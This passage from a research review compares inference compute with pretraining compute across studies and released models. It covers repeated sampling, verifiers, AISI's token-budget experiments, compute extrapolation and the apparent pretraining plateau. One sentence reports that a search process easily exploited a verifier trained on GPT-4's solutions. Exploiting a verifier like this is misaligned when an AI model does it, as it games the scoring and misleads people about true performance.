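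Snell and colleagues then compared PaLM 2-S\* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model gave one answer per question, choosing the most probable token at each step. The smaller model could use enough inference compute to bring its total, including pretraining, up to the larger model's. That budget depends on how heavily people will use the model, and the break-even formula from the theory section gives it for the three loads in the experiment.

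| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Tokens the small model may write for each token of the large one | Small model's compute per question, relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 times |

The small model did better than the larger one on easy questions, even at the heaviest load. At lighter loads it generally also did better on questions of medium difficulty, and sometimes on the second-hardest group. It did worse on the hardest questions, and at the heaviest load it did worse on most questions that were not easy.

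These results can be read as rough estimates of how much inference compute can replace pretraining compute. On easy questions, a model trained with one-fourteenth of the compute needed almost no more compute per question than the larger model to match it. On questions of middling difficulty, it needed up to 18 times as much. On the hardest fifth, 18 times as much was not enough, and a larger budget would probably have failed too, since no method had made much progress on those questions at any budget. Difficulty is defined relative to PaLM 2-S\*, so the hardest fifth consists of the questions that it almost never answers correctly.

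The comparison favours the small model in several ways. It leaves out the compute used to train the verifier and the revision model, and to run the verifier. The small model was fine-tuned on MATH's training questions, while the large one was a base model that got a single try. The researchers also scaled up only the parameters, keeping the training text fixed. A developer following the Chinchilla recipe would have increased both and probably got a better large model for the same compute. However, the inference methods were simple and predated reasoning models, and Snell and colleagues expected better methods to widen the range of questions on which extra inference compute beats a larger model.

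### Many attempts by a small model

Brown and colleagues published their experiments on repeated sampling a few days before Snell and colleagues. They compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute, which gives the smaller model about nine attempts for each attempt by the larger. On three of four benchmarks, the 8B model always solved more problems in at least one attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 70B model was almost always ahead.

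Of those three wins, a user could benefit only from the one on MiniF2F, where the task is to write formal proofs and a proof checker picks out the valid ones. The other two were on GSM8K and MATH, sets of word problems with no such checker. As the theory section showed, the accuracy of a vote among the 8B model's answers on MATH levels off while the share of problems solved at least once keeps rising. Trained scoring models levelled off too. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest gain from any selection method was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

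Better selection of answers may be possible. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that over 90 percent were valid. A verifier that could follow the steps would therefore have had valid reasoning to detect, even on problems where correct answers were rare.

They also plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and found that models from one family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. If the curves differed only by this shift, a small model would need a fixed multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach any given score, and the exchange rate between the two would be a single number per benchmark. However, the match is only approximate, and it applies only to the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

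### Small models against reasoning models

Later studies compared small models with much stronger ones. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated the difficulty-based method with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MATH and the 2024 AIME. They report that a 1B model beat Llama-3.1-405B on MATH, a 3B model beat it on both benchmarks, and a 7B model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In each case the larger model answered without search.

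The parameter counts in these headlines cover only the model that writes the answers and leave out the verifiers, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. If a 72B verifier reads every token that a 1B model writes, checking takes 72 times as much compute as writing. Writing and checking 256 answers then takes about 46 times as much compute as writing one answer of the same length with the 405B model. However, Liu and colleagues report higher inference efficiency for their small models, so the comparison may favor those models more in the cases they highlight.

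The choice of MATH also makes small models look better. Another open model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers 76 percent of the 500 questions correctly more than 80 percent of the time, which leaves large models little room to stay ahead. On the harder AIME, the share of problems solved at least once grew a lot with the budget, but the accuracy of the selected answers grew only moderately. Several verifiers did worse than a majority vote when they checked answers from a model other than the one whose answers they were trained on.

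Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) used no verifier in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. Their small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters and does not write the long chains of thought that reasoning models do.

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. Software draws four of them at random and puts them into a new prompt with the problem, and the model writes an improved solution. This happens 16 times, with a fresh draw each time.
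3. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats for ten rounds.
4. The final answer is one of the last 16 solutions, picked at random.

In one example, the task was to add up the divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1. Only one of four drafts included the observation that no even number can end in 1, and the combined solution used it to shorten the search. Voting can't use an observation from a single draft this way, because it only counts final answers. The table gives the 4B model's percentage accuracy on two 2025 mathematics contests (30 problems each), 1,055 programming problems and a sample of graduate-level knowledge questions.

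| Method | AIME | HMMT | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Ten rounds of revising one answer | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Vote among 160 answers | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

With these scores, the 4B model matched and sometimes beat DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its high effort setting. For each problem, it generated about 160 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, or at most 1.3 million tokens in total, and read up to about 5 million tokens of earlier drafts. At $2N$ FLOP per token, that comes to about $5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, 25 times the rough figure for one short answer from a GPT-4-class model. So the small model's compute per problem was not excessive, though OpenAI has never published what o3-mini uses.

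The method also seldom helped when none of the small model's first 16 attempts was right. The share of the 16 solutions that were right rose from round to round towards the share of problems that at least one of them solved, but on the mathematics contests the share of problems solved at least once stayed about level. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading right answers that the model had already found. On the programming problems, the share solved at least once fell by 6 to 8 percent, so the method lost some correct programs.

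*PaCoRe* (2026) trains an 8B reasoning model to coordinate many parallel lines of reasoning. Using about 2 million tokens per problem, the model scored 94.5 percent on the 2025 HMMT, above GPT-5 at high effort. Generating those tokens takes about as much compute as generating 16,000 tokens with a trillion-parameter model, an ordinary length for a reasoning model's answer. If GPT-5 is anywhere near that size (OpenAI has not said), the two models may have used similar amounts of compute per problem.

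Larger models can also improve with more computation at inference. Venkatraman and colleagues used their method to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8 to 59.3 percent. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026), which has a model learn from its earlier attempts, raised the score of OpenAI's o3 on a set of programming problems from 57.1 to 71.9 percent in eight rounds. The 4B model matched larger models that had only one attempt each, and giving those models the same treatment would very likely reopen the gap.

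*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Qwen result as a case of inference compute shrinking the gap between frontier models and those behind them, and adds that this works "within limits". There is good evidence that a small, freely available model can now do what last year's best model did with one attempt on contest mathematics. That evidence is much less informative about whether the small model can keep up with a frontier developer who also has plenty of inference compute.

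### Distillation

Liu and colleagues' most striking result also depends partly on distillation. The 7B model that beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, and the 1.5B model that beat o1-preview came from the same series. DeepSeek made these models by training small open models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the comparison with DeepSeek-R1, the 7B model used search while DeepSeek-R1 gave a single answer. Search improved the 7B model's score, but its performance before search was already due partly to its training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

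The exchange rate depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Suppose a 7B model trains on $10^{13}$ tokens, which takes about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and its teacher is the GPT-4-class model, which took $6 \times 10^{25}$. The student used about 140 times less training compute than the teacher if only its own training is counted. Because it would not have its abilities without the teacher, the teacher's compute can also be included, which makes the student's total slightly larger than the teacher's. If a developer trains many students from one teacher, the teacher's compute is shared among them, and the true figure lies somewhere in between.

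Which way of counting is right depends on the question. The smaller figure is the relevant one for who can reach a given capability, because someone who downloads a distilled model doesn't have to train the teacher. But it doesn't show that the large training run was unnecessary, since without DeepSeek-R1 there would have been no R1 distillations to scale up.

The experiments differ in how much distillation from larger models could have affected them. Jones's Hex programs learned only from self-play, so it did not affect them. Snell and colleagues trained their verifier on PaLM 2-S\*'s own solutions, after finding that the search easily exploited one trained on GPT-4's solutions. They used GPT-4 in the search experiments only to supply four worked examples for the prompt. The Qwen comparison has a related weakness even if it involved no distillation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dates from July 2025,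 six months after DeepSeek-R1, so some of its strength may come from better data and training methods rather than the amount of compute.

### What the small model never learned

Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The 160-million-parameter version solved 0.27 percent of MATH problems with one attempt each, and 57 percent at least once with 10,000 attempts each. Some of that gain is probably lucky guessing, since the answers are short and only the final answer counted. On CodeContests, every Pythia model scored zero, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the family had seen too little code in training. Gemma-2B, which is smaller than the largest Pythia models, rose from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on the same problems. What the models had learned evidently mattered more here than their size.

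Newer small models show the same weakness in milder form. The 4B Qwen model gained 29 points on the AIME from recursive self-aggregation but under 6 on SuperGPQA, which depends more on recall. A plain vote did slightly better on SuperGPQA, probably because its questions are multiple choice. The 8B model in *PaCoRe* did even worse on Apex, a set of extremely hard problems. Its starting version solved none of them, and with 2 million tokens per problem it solved 2.3 percent, although it beat GPT-5 on the HMMT with the same number of tokens.

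Every task in these experiments has an answer that a program can mark, which makes a controlled comparison possible. A program can't mark a strategy memo or a piece of creative writing this way. Brown and colleagues suggest making some unstructured tasks checkable, for example by translating informal mathematics into a formal language that a proof checker can read. For tasks that can't easily be made checkable, these experiments don't show how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of pretraining compute. The poor results of voting and learned verifiers on word problems suggest that it would take more than on the tasks tested.

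## Experiments that raise one model's budget until it stops improving

Extra computation at inference can replace a larger training run only while it keeps improving the answers. Researchers can find that limit by raising one finished model's budget in steps until its score stops rising. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

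McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 announcements, leaderboards and papers that report results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not say how many answers the model could submit. When a source gives no token limit, a low score could mean that the model can't do the task or that it ran out of tokens.

### How AISI ran the tests

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks let the model run programs and build on its earlier work: TerminalBench 2.0 (86 jobs at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (100 problems from real software projects) and FrontierMath (12 public problems in expert-level mathematics). The other two involve only text. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) supplied 100 academic questions, after the team removed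 multiple-choice questions because a model could solve them by guessing repeatedly. HealthBench Hard supplied 100 medical conversations, which a second model graded against criteria written by physicians.

The study also reuses AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens. Most models were still improving on these tests at the largest budget.

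In the main experiment, budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. Most of a large budget goes to rereading, because an agent rereads its history before every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step, of which at most 16,000 can be reasoning tokens.

An attempt of this length doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the six models was 200,000 tokens. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software had the model summarise its earlier steps and continue from the summary, a technique called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each one, the software asked it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. The attempt ended if a small model judged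 at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

Each model tried each task ten times. In five attempts it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five it received what the study calls oracle feedback, which showed whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first right answer. On HealthBench, the feedback gave the number of points earned.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

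The table gives the gain when the budget rises from the level typical of published evaluations to the largest in the study, averaged across the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
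| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gains on both software benchmarks were small. SWE-Bench Pro was close to flat, but TerminalBench's largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. The models gained 1.3 points over that range, a faster rate than on HLE. The figure of 9 points per tenfold increase is an extrapolation, because the study did not run TerminalBench beyond 10 million tokens, but all six models were still improving when the budget ran out.

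The choice of starting point also explains a much larger gain that AISI has published. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. For TerminalBench, the range is 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. The study measures gains from the top of each range, while the post starts near the bottom, where the limit stops many agents in the middle of ordinary work. AISI does not say whether the 25 percent is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score.

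The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the large gains. The test has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the variation between models was almost as large as the average gain. Some of the newer models may also have seen these public problems in training.

How to summarise such curves depends on their shape. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, argues that where returns have not flattened, a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory and the marginal return is more useful. Many results are roughly log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. The last column of the table assumes this shape. Other results follow a power law, as pretraining loss does.

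McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the score rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase. The test is strict enough that on SWE-Bench Pro, where each model made 500 attempts under each feedback condition, two extra successes in that doubling mean a model is still improving. All six models were flat on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On HLE without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

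A curve can flatten because the model stops before using its whole budget. Without feedback, 92 to 100 percent of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, usually long before the budget ran out. A method that pushed the models harder to try new answers might have got further. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and regard their gains as a lower bound. For HealthBench, they leave open whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grader was too crude or the set-up was wrong for the task.

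### Any right answer counts

These gains overstate what a user would get in many situations, because the study credits an attempt if any of its submissions is right. For attempt $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens used when it first reaches its best score $s_i$. The attempt then contributes

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < \kappa_i \\ s_i & t \ge \kappa_i \end{cases}$$

and the published curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all attempts. A model that submits the right answer third and then replaces it with four wrong ones gets full credit from the third submission onwards. A user who has no verifier sees seven answers and has no way to pick the third.

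When McFadyen and colleagues scored the attempts without feedback by the first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that had reached a working fix kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

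Oracle feedback made the most difference on HLE. Between the first submission and the best one, the success rate rose by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without. Models typically submitted about a dozen short answers per question, so part of the gain comes from trying candidates until one is marked correct. People who ask open-ended academic questions don't have an answer key to check each attempt against.

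On HealthBench, resubmission raised the success rate by 14 points even though larger token budgets barely helped. Both results can hold if the extra submissions were short, and 90 percent of the gain did come by the third submission. But some of the gain is probably an artefact of the grading. When the team regraded a sample of answers with two stronger models, the original grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues found as many errors upwards as downwards and conclude that they cancel out. They would cancel in an average, but the study keeps the best of several scores, which is more likely to be one that was too high. HLE doesn't have this problem, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

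### One long attempt or ten short ones

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, regardless of the number of attempts. With a fixed budget, more attempts means shorter ones, so $p$ falls. McFadyen and colleagues measured the result by dividing the largest budget among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The scores are averages across the six models, in percent.

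| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts sharing the budget | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

When the model works with programs and files, ten attempts do better than one only if the total budget is millions of tokens. An agent with a tenth of the tokens may not get far enough to have a chance of success. Attempts on the two text benchmarks are short, so splitting the budget does little harm. However, the large gains there don't come from comparisons at equal computation. Single attempts on HealthBench almost never used up their 10 million tokens, so ten attempts used several times as many tokens as one.

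The newest models gained the least from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. The theory section's calculation, in which a weak model catches up with a strong one through many low-compute attempts, therefore applies to short questions with a verifier and much less to long jobs.

### Newer models gain more from a large budget

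Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budget on three of the four benchmarks. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model scored higher in 14 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and in 13 on HLE. On HealthBench, the newer model scored higher in only 8, about what chance would give. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off first.

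To find the source of the improvement, McFadyen and colleagues split it into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

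| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach improved most on the hardest tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently, and it is harder to measure because newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and the savings remained on the three benchmarks where they had appeared. AISI also reports in its post that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark, but it has not yet published this result in full.

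If older models stop improving early while newer ones continue, a larger inference budget widens the gap between them. METR similarly concludes that a new model typically reaches some scores that an earlier one could hardly have reached at any level of spending. On such tasks, we can't say how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute. The older model lacks something that training provides, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it comes from pretraining. Neither company has published how much compute it used for each stage of training, and newer models may keep improving at larger budgets mostly because of reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

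### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI offers an explanation for why many of the curves rise so smoothly. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship is a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

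A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens, so each increase in the budget lets a model finish longer tasks. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens.

AISI also gives rounded examples, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These rise faster than the fitted law. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even an exponent of 1 would raise the token count only 2,400-fold, while going from thousands to billions is closer to a million-fold increase. The examples match the law only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand. The fit is also provisional, because AISI describes large variation around the trend and has yet to publish the full analysis. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved,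 and if some of those failed for lack of tokens, the true relationship is steeper for long tasks.

The largest budget in this literature comes from MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At roughly $2N$ FLOP per token, a billion tokens from a model with $N$ = 1 trillion parameters take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. That is a million times the compute of a short chatbot answer, but at most about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain a GPT-4-class model. Much larger budgets on a single job are therefore limited by whether the model can still make use of more tokens at that scale, not by the amount of compute.

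### Compute extrapolation

After reinforcement learning with a certain amount of compute per task, a model may or may not be able to use more. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay in Forethought's newsletter, uses the term compute extrapolation for improvement that continues far beyond the per-task compute of training. For example, a model trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens would stop improving at that length without compute extrapolation, but with it would keep improving at a million or a billion tokens.

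Tillman's reference point is the level $N$ such that tasks using at most $N$ FLOP each account for 99 percent of all the compute spent in the training run. The longest single task would be a poor reference point, since one outlier would change it. For example, suppose a run has ten million tasks at $10^{17}$ FLOP, about 50,000 tokens each for a trillion-parameter model, and one task at $10^{21}$. The outlier takes up 0.1 percent of the total, so $N$ stays at $10^{17}$. The model can't have learned much from that one task, and any improvement at $10^{21}$ FLOP per task at test time counts as extrapolation.

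Two numbers describe how good a model is at this. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the improvement beyond $N$ with what the earlier curve would have predicted. If $f$ is the curve fitted to performance below $N$, the slope at some larger amount of compute $x$ is the number $p$ for which

$$\text{performance}(x) = f(N) + p\,\bigl[f(x) - f(N)\bigr]$$

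If a model scores 50 percent at $N$ after gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the fitted curve predicts 70 percent at $100N$. If the model scores 60 there, its slope is 0.5, and if it still scores 50, its slope is zero. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute rises further above $N$, and believes the ceiling may often be a thousand to a million times $N$, or not exist. He expects high ceilings mainly where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or cybersecurity.

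Tillman contends that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. DeepSeek's training record is consistent with his view of R1. Accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length partway through training, which suggests that the old limit had been limiting the model's accuracy. But the model kept training under the new limit, so the jump doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had raised the limit only at test time. The evidence for o1 is even weaker, because OpenAI did not publish the compute per task in training.

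That missing number is the main difficulty in testing any commercial model from outside. A researcher can raise the budget and look for a bend in the curve, but a time limit or a poor method of summarising earlier steps can also cause a bend, and a curve without one might lie entirely below $N$. The AISI results have this ambiguity. Later models improved for longer on FrontierMath, which would happen if their developers had achieved compute extrapolation, but also if they had simply trained the models on much longer tasks.

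Open training recipes allow a cleaner test. A researcher could use reinforcement learning to train copies of one open model with different maximum lengths, such as 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and then run every copy at every length. If the copy trained at 8,000 tokens keeps improving up to 128,000, it can benefit from budgets longer than those it trained with. Comparing it with the other copies would show how much performance it loses by not training at the longer lengths. The researcher would have to keep the model working past the point where it would normally stop, for instance with a resubmission prompt like AISI's.

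If models don't extrapolate to larger budgets than they were trained on, a developer who wants good performance at a billion tokens per task must pay to train on tasks of about that size. If they do extrapolate, users can reach a level of performance that the developer never saw during training. Tillman expects this to speed up the most impressive advances and make it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

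### When more computation makes answers worse

The AISI curves can't show a model getting worse, because an attempt keeps its credit once it has scored. Researchers who score only the final answer find cases where longer reasoning hurts performance.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for cases where accuracy falls as models reason longer. On standard arithmetic benchmarks the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so the team built five tasks designed to provoke failures and added 15 existing tasks related to safety. They counted a decline as inverse scaling only if accuracy fell by more than 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some combinations of task and model met that standard. Since the team designed the main tasks to expose the problem, the results show that inverse scaling occurs but not how often users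 would encounter it.

Gema and colleagues also tried tasks from the earlier Inverse Scaling Prize competition, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning caused little decline on these tasks. More training and longer reasoning therefore seem to lead to different mistakes, which matters for anyone hoping to avoid the weaknesses of one kind of scaling by using the other.

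Questions that depend on knowledge are a more common problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy on them and sometimes lowers it. This agrees with the small gains of the 4B Qwen model on SuperGPQA. A model that never learned a fact can't derive it by reasoning for longer, and more reasoning gives it more chances to reach a wrong answer. Related studies report that accuracy first rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls, perhaps because errors accumulate.

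The effect can also depend on the model. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, ran two models at low and high effort on the same 200 questions. OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5 to 74.0 percent, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5 to 8.0. Even Sol got worse on some types of pictured apparatus. Its score fell from 70 to 50 percent on one type and rose from 40 to 100 on another, but each type had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions. One suggested explanation is that a model that reasons for longer takes in more details of an image, misreads some and bases further reasoning on those errors.

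*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort settings for eight models running as agents and finds that a higher setting often fails on tasks that a lower one had solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from "high" to "xhigh", it solved five new tasks and lost eight, lowering its total from 76 to 73 out of 89. Higher effort also made agents spend more on tasks they could already solve, and it changed how they worked as well as how long they deliberated.

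Chance could easily produce a reversal of that size. Thirteen tasks changed outcome, and 13 tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 5 or more unevenly about 58 percent of the time. Some outcomes will change even if effort makes no difference, because an agent that solves a task half the time will succeed in exactly one of two runs half the time. The study calls these losses observed reversals and does not claim that the probability of success fell, though a user who runs each task once still experiences them as failures.

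*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 the same 25 hard programming tasks at low, high and xhigh effort, then reran some of the tasks that one setting had solved and another had not. Of ten such tasks, six were solved at both settings on the second run. Of six tasks that only xhigh had solved, three were again solved only at xhigh, and in all three the low-effort run had left out changes needed in other parts of the program. Much of the apparent effect of effort in single runs is therefore noise, but part of the benefit is real.

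Part of the harm may also be real. In that experiment, all six attempts that ran out of time and all four that produced no code changes were at high or xhigh effort. An agent that deliberates longer under a fixed time limit can run out of time on a task it would otherwise have finished. A longer limit might prevent such failures.

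## Observations across released models: whether pretraining stalled and what made up for it

Companies that could afford either a larger pretraining run or more computation per answer had to choose between them, and their choices and results are partly public. Unlike models in a controlled experiment, two released models usually differ in data, methods and age as well as compute, so comparing them can make an explanation more or less likely but cannot prove it or rule it out.

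### GPT-4.5 and the reports of a plateau

In late 2024, press reports claimed that AI companies no longer gained enough from larger pretraining runs to keep enlarging them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm the reports. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

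Larger pretraining runs may have stopped producing better models, or they may still have worked while developers found a cheaper way to improve models and used that first. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with its Capabilities Index scores from September 2026. The index merges results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

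| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | more than GPT-5 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |

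These estimates are rough. The one for GPT-5 could be anywhere from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$.

GPT-4.5 scored slightly above the trend for models without reasoning training. A straight line through the best such models since GPT-4 gives 135.6 for its release date, two points below its actual score. The line includes GPT-4.5 itself, which raises it at that end, so the lead over the trend of earlier models was probably a little larger. GPT-4.5 looked weak because o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks before, and DeepSeek-R1 had already scored higher than GPT-4.5 with a small fraction of the compute.

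Being on schedule doesn't prove that the extra compute helped, because data and methods improve every year and a smaller model might have reached the same score. The same doubt applies to Grok 4, which took roughly eight times GPT-5's estimated compute and scored three points lower. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its result. If he is right, Grok 4 shows that a large run can't make up for a weaker recipe, but not how much a better recipe would have gained from the same compute.

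### The cheaper route

Until reasoning models arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI argues that this made post-training the obvious place to expand, since tripling it added almost nothing to total compute and helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. It estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold at equal performance. In its example, pretraining spending falls from \$200 million to \$20 million while post-training spending stays at \$2 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold estimate on limited data and says that it varies by benchmark.

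OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, because post-training a larger model requires more compute for experiments and more problems to train on, and Anthropic was beating it at programming. Lower inference costs may also have favoured a smaller model. Outsiders have inferred these reasons, since OpenAI has not explained the decision.

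A shortage of chips probably contributed too. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, at the start of 2025. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to keep to the old pattern, would have used at least 200,000 GPUs for about three months, leaving too few for customers and experiments. He expected no run of that size before 2027. The chip argument and the cheaper-route argument both come largely from Epoch AI, so neither adds much support to the other.

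The two accounts lead to different predictions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in about eight months, and further increases would then require as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Developers should have returned to larger pretraining runs around then if they had scaled post-training first only because it was cheaper, but they would have had no reason to if larger runs were no longer worth the expense. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

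### GPT-6 Astra

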